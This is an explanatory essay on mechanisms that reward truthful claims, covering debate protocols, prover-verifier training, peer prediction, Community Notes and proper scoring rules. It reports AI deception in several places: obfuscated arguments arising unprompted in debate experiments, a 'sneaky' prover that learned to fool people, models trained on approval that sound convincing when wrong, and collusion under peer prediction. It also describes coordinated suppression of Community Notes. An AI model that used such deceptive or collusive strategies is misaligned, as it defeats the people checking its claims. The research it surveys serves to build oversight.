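Debate relies on an honest opponent being able to locate the error. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. The opponent has run a test proving it isn't, but such tests don't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater splits the claim in two, claiming there is no factor below some value *X* and none between *X* and the number's square root. At least one part is false, but neither debater knows which. The opponent can only guess, or protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could say about any sound argument.

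Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the strategy emerged without prompting in earlier experiments, and proposes new rules to counter it. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

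The prover now has to know where the flaw is. In the example, the estimator can give each half of the claim a probability of 50%, and a prover who doesn't know which half is true can't reliably say which figure is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does.

A prover can also lose with a sound argument. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, an estimator can give each step a probability of 99%. The prover can hardly show that 99% is unreasonable, but if the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the steps' probabilities. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the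 main theorem that the researchers have since corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she says support the claim, he has at least a one-in-four chance (one-sixth divided by two-thirds) of finding one that doesn't. Ten independent picks would find one about 94% of the time.

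If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which the older rules didn't guarantee. The work needed to find a flaw still grows quickly with each layer of argument. If each paper's reliability rests on another such argument, and those arguments rest on a third layer, the chance that a single run finds the flaw falls to one in 64.

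These proofs assume that the judge answers the last, simplest questions correctly, so they don't apply when the judge misreads a timetable or is misled by jargon.

### A verifier trained against deceivers

In prover-verifier training, the rater adapts too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds and repeated the cycle.

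The verifier became harder to fool. In this method, the speaker generates new tricks during training and the verifier learns from them, unlike in adversarial training on a fixed list of rewordings. Keeping solutions from earlier rounds also helps prevent the cycles that retraining can cause.

People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only an AI verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The helpful model was clearer but solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needs an answer key to decide which solutions are wrong. To use it for truthfulness ratings, somebody would have to check a large set of claims and decide whether a misleading but true message counts as wrong.

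### Paying for what a report reveals about other reports

Peer prediction can be used when several people have looked at the same thing but there is no answer key or opponent. It rewards each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose Ann and Ben separately investigate claims, half of which are true, and each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ann's score is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which her report changes the probability of Ben's. Before she reports, Ben has a 50% chance of giving either verdict, so she gets log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.44, if they agree and log₂(0.32/0.5), or −0.64, if they disagree.

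| What Ann does | How often she matches Ben | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates and reports honestly | 68% | 0.10 |
| Reports "true" every time without investigating | 50% | −0.10 |
| Investigates and reports the opposite | 32% | −0.30 |

Honesty is Ann's best choice as long as Ben is honest, even though nobody ever learns which claims were true. If both always say "true", they always match and each gets 0.44. A scorer can prevent this by estimating the probabilities from the reports themselves. Then, when everyone always says "true", one report gives no information about another, so the score is zero.

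Ann and Ben can still do better by agreeing to say "true" whenever a claim contains a number. If half of the claims do, each report predicts the other perfectly and earns a full point, about ten times the honest score, without any work. AI models trained on similar text may already share such a habit without agreeing on it. The method rewards any shared signal, not only truth. If all the checkers read the mayor's press release, their reports may match for that reason.

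Language models have made it possible to apply the idea to free text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model to predict one reviewer's text from another's. On reviews of conference papers, its scores separated human-written reviews from GPT-4's, and GPT-4's from those of the weaker GPT-3.5. GEM, the method in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), scores a response *x* by comparing it with a reference response *y*:

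log Pr(*y* given *x*) − log Pr(*y*).

A language model estimates both probabilities. The reference review need not be correct, as long as it carries some information about the subject. Rewording or padding a review shouldn't raise its score much, because neither makes the other reviewer's text easier to predict. In tests, rephrasing and lengthening inflated GPT-4o's marks when it graded reviews directly, but affected GEM's scores less. The tests used fixed changes, though, and a speaker who optimised against GEM might find phrases that make almost any review easier to predict.

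### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X), is the largest working system that decides what to publish by comparing reports. Users write short notes that add context to a post, and other enrolled users rate whether each note is helpful. At first a simple majority decided. In March 2022, the platform began to require support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Meta has modelled its own version on X's.

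The core of the algorithm predicts each rating by adding four numbers: an overall average, how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and a product that is large when the rater's and the note's viewpoints match. It estimates viewpoints from past ratings. Only the note's helpfulness number counts towards publication.

Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other. All 80 like note A and none of the 20 do, while 70% of each group likes note B. A wins on total votes, 80% to 70%. A simplified version of the algorithm gives the two groups viewpoints of +1 and −1 and ignores the raters' generosity. It scores A's helpfulness at 0.5, midway between the two groups' approval rates of 100% and 0%, and B's at 0.7. The algorithm attributes the rest of A's support to partisanship.

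This suits the mayor's post about the number 12, since a note can add the citywide average without calling anything false. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, so its truth matters only as far as they reward it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some subjects. It also says that the algorithm can't correct for what people leave out. If one side firmly believes a falsehood, an accurate note about it may never appear.

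Since July 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which human raters judge the same way they judge notes written by people. This could produce notes on far more posts, but it also creates a new kind of speaker that can learn from many ratings what people on both sides approve of. Training on human approval taught other models to sound convincing when they were wrong.

Getting a note approved by adding accounts is harder under this system than under majority rule. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that adding approving accounts isn't enough, because the approval has to come from people who usually disagree. Blocking a note is easier. In the example, suppose ten accounts build a history that places them in the smaller group and then all reject note B. Its support in that group falls from 70% to 47%, and its helpfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.58, although the attackers are only 9% of raters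 and overall support falls only to 64%.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. It also cites work showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement across parties. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds that ordinary bias makes such attacks easier. An unusual drop in published notes about one side could warn of an attack, but the platform would need a reliable way to tell which side a note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimate can be poor.

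X has further defences, including filters for abuse and coordinated rating, so simulations of the core algorithm probably overstate how easily an attacker could succeed.

### Scoring a claim against what happens

The safest information for a rater is an outcome that no speaker or voter can alter. Suppose speakers attach a probability to each claim, and the rater later penalises them by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score for weather forecasts in 1950. If a speaker believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected penalty is

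*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The speaker controls only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. A rule is called proper if an honest report has the best expected score. Many natural rules aren't proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance instead of its square, a speaker who believed the probability was 0.3 would do best to report 0.

| Reported probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty for a belief of 0.3 |
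|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.3 adds 0.36, the square of the gap, to the expected penalty. If those are the only two options, the speaker stays honest only while the added benefit of being believed at 0.9 rather than 0.3 is less than 0.36.

Small exaggerations carry a much smaller penalty than large ones. For a speaker whose actual estimate is 0.3, the penalty is 0.01 for reporting 0.4 and 0.36 for reporting 0.9. Suppose the speaker gains 0.02 for each extra 0.1 of reported probability. Reporting 0.9 would then gain only 0.12, less than its penalty, while reporting 0.4 would gain 0.02 and is the best choice. As in Kartik's model of lying costs, almost everyone exaggerates a little. Making the penalty ten times as large lowers the best report to 0.31, so the exaggeration shrinks but does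 not disappear.

By the same score, debate still leaves much room for improvement. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' stated confidence had an average penalty of 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after a debate. Answering "50%" every time would give a penalty of 0.25. Judges were therefore worse calibrated after hearing one adviser than if they had always answered "50%", and only slightly better after a debate.

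### Track records, stakes and markets

A rater learns little about a speaker from a single outcome, because even a well-calibrated speaker's 90% claims should fail one time in ten. If a speaker says "90%" but is right 80% of the time, the rater needs about 64 resolved claims before the gap is twice its standard error. Few politicians make that many checkable predictions, but an AI model could make thousands in an afternoon.

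Speakers can also choose what goes into their record. Someone who predicts with 99% confidence that the buses will run tomorrow gets an almost perfect score, just as a model can raise its factual precision by stating platitudes. Scoring everyone on the same questions prevents this. Comparing each speaker's forecasts with those others made at the time also helps, because nobody then gains by stating the obvious. Neither step stops a speaker from building a good record and then using it to get one valuable lie believed, or from starting again under a new name.

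A large enough deposit deals with both problems. The speaker puts down money and loses it if the claim proves false, so the penalty doesn't depend on a reputation the speaker may be willing to abandon. But a rich company can then afford to lose deposits on exaggerated claims, while an honest resident can't afford the deposit needed to contradict them.

Prediction markets let other people bet against the speaker. A contract might pay $1 if the citywide cut turns out to be at least a fifth, and its price serves as a probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a design in which each trader who moves the price receives the resulting change in a proper score. With the squared penalty, a mayor who believes the probability is 0.3 and pushes the price from 0.3 to 0.9 expects to lose 0.36, while a trader with the same belief who pushes it back expects to gain 0.36. Traders therefore expect to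 earn more by correcting larger exaggerations.

That works only if informed traders notice and have money to bet. In a small market, a campaign might be willing to lose a few thousand dollars to display a favourable price the day before an election. Somebody also has to announce the result. Once money depends on whether the cut was "at least a fifth", speakers have a reason to argue over which routes and months to include, or to influence the people who decide.

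### Claims that never resolve

Many important claims have no clear outcome. The timing data can show how much faster the buses became, but not how fast they would have been without the new lanes. "Made journeys much faster" has no agreed test, and a forecast for 2040 can't be checked until long after it would matter to a mayor who wants to win next year's election.

When checking claims is possible but takes a lot of resources, the rater can check a random sample and raise the penalties to make up for the claims it doesn't check, provided it can enforce them. Speakers must not be able to influence which claims the rater checks.

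No sampling scheme helps with claims that can never be settled. Penalties on checkable claims push speakers towards uncheckable ones, much as bad ratings seem to have led the Italian politicians to make fewer checkable statements. A rater can refuse to pass any claim unless the speaker says in advance what evidence would count against it. The mayor, for example, would have to name the routes, the months and the figure before the data come out. For claims about causes or values, where no such test exists, the rater has to rely on opponents or peers, whose judgments speakers can influence.
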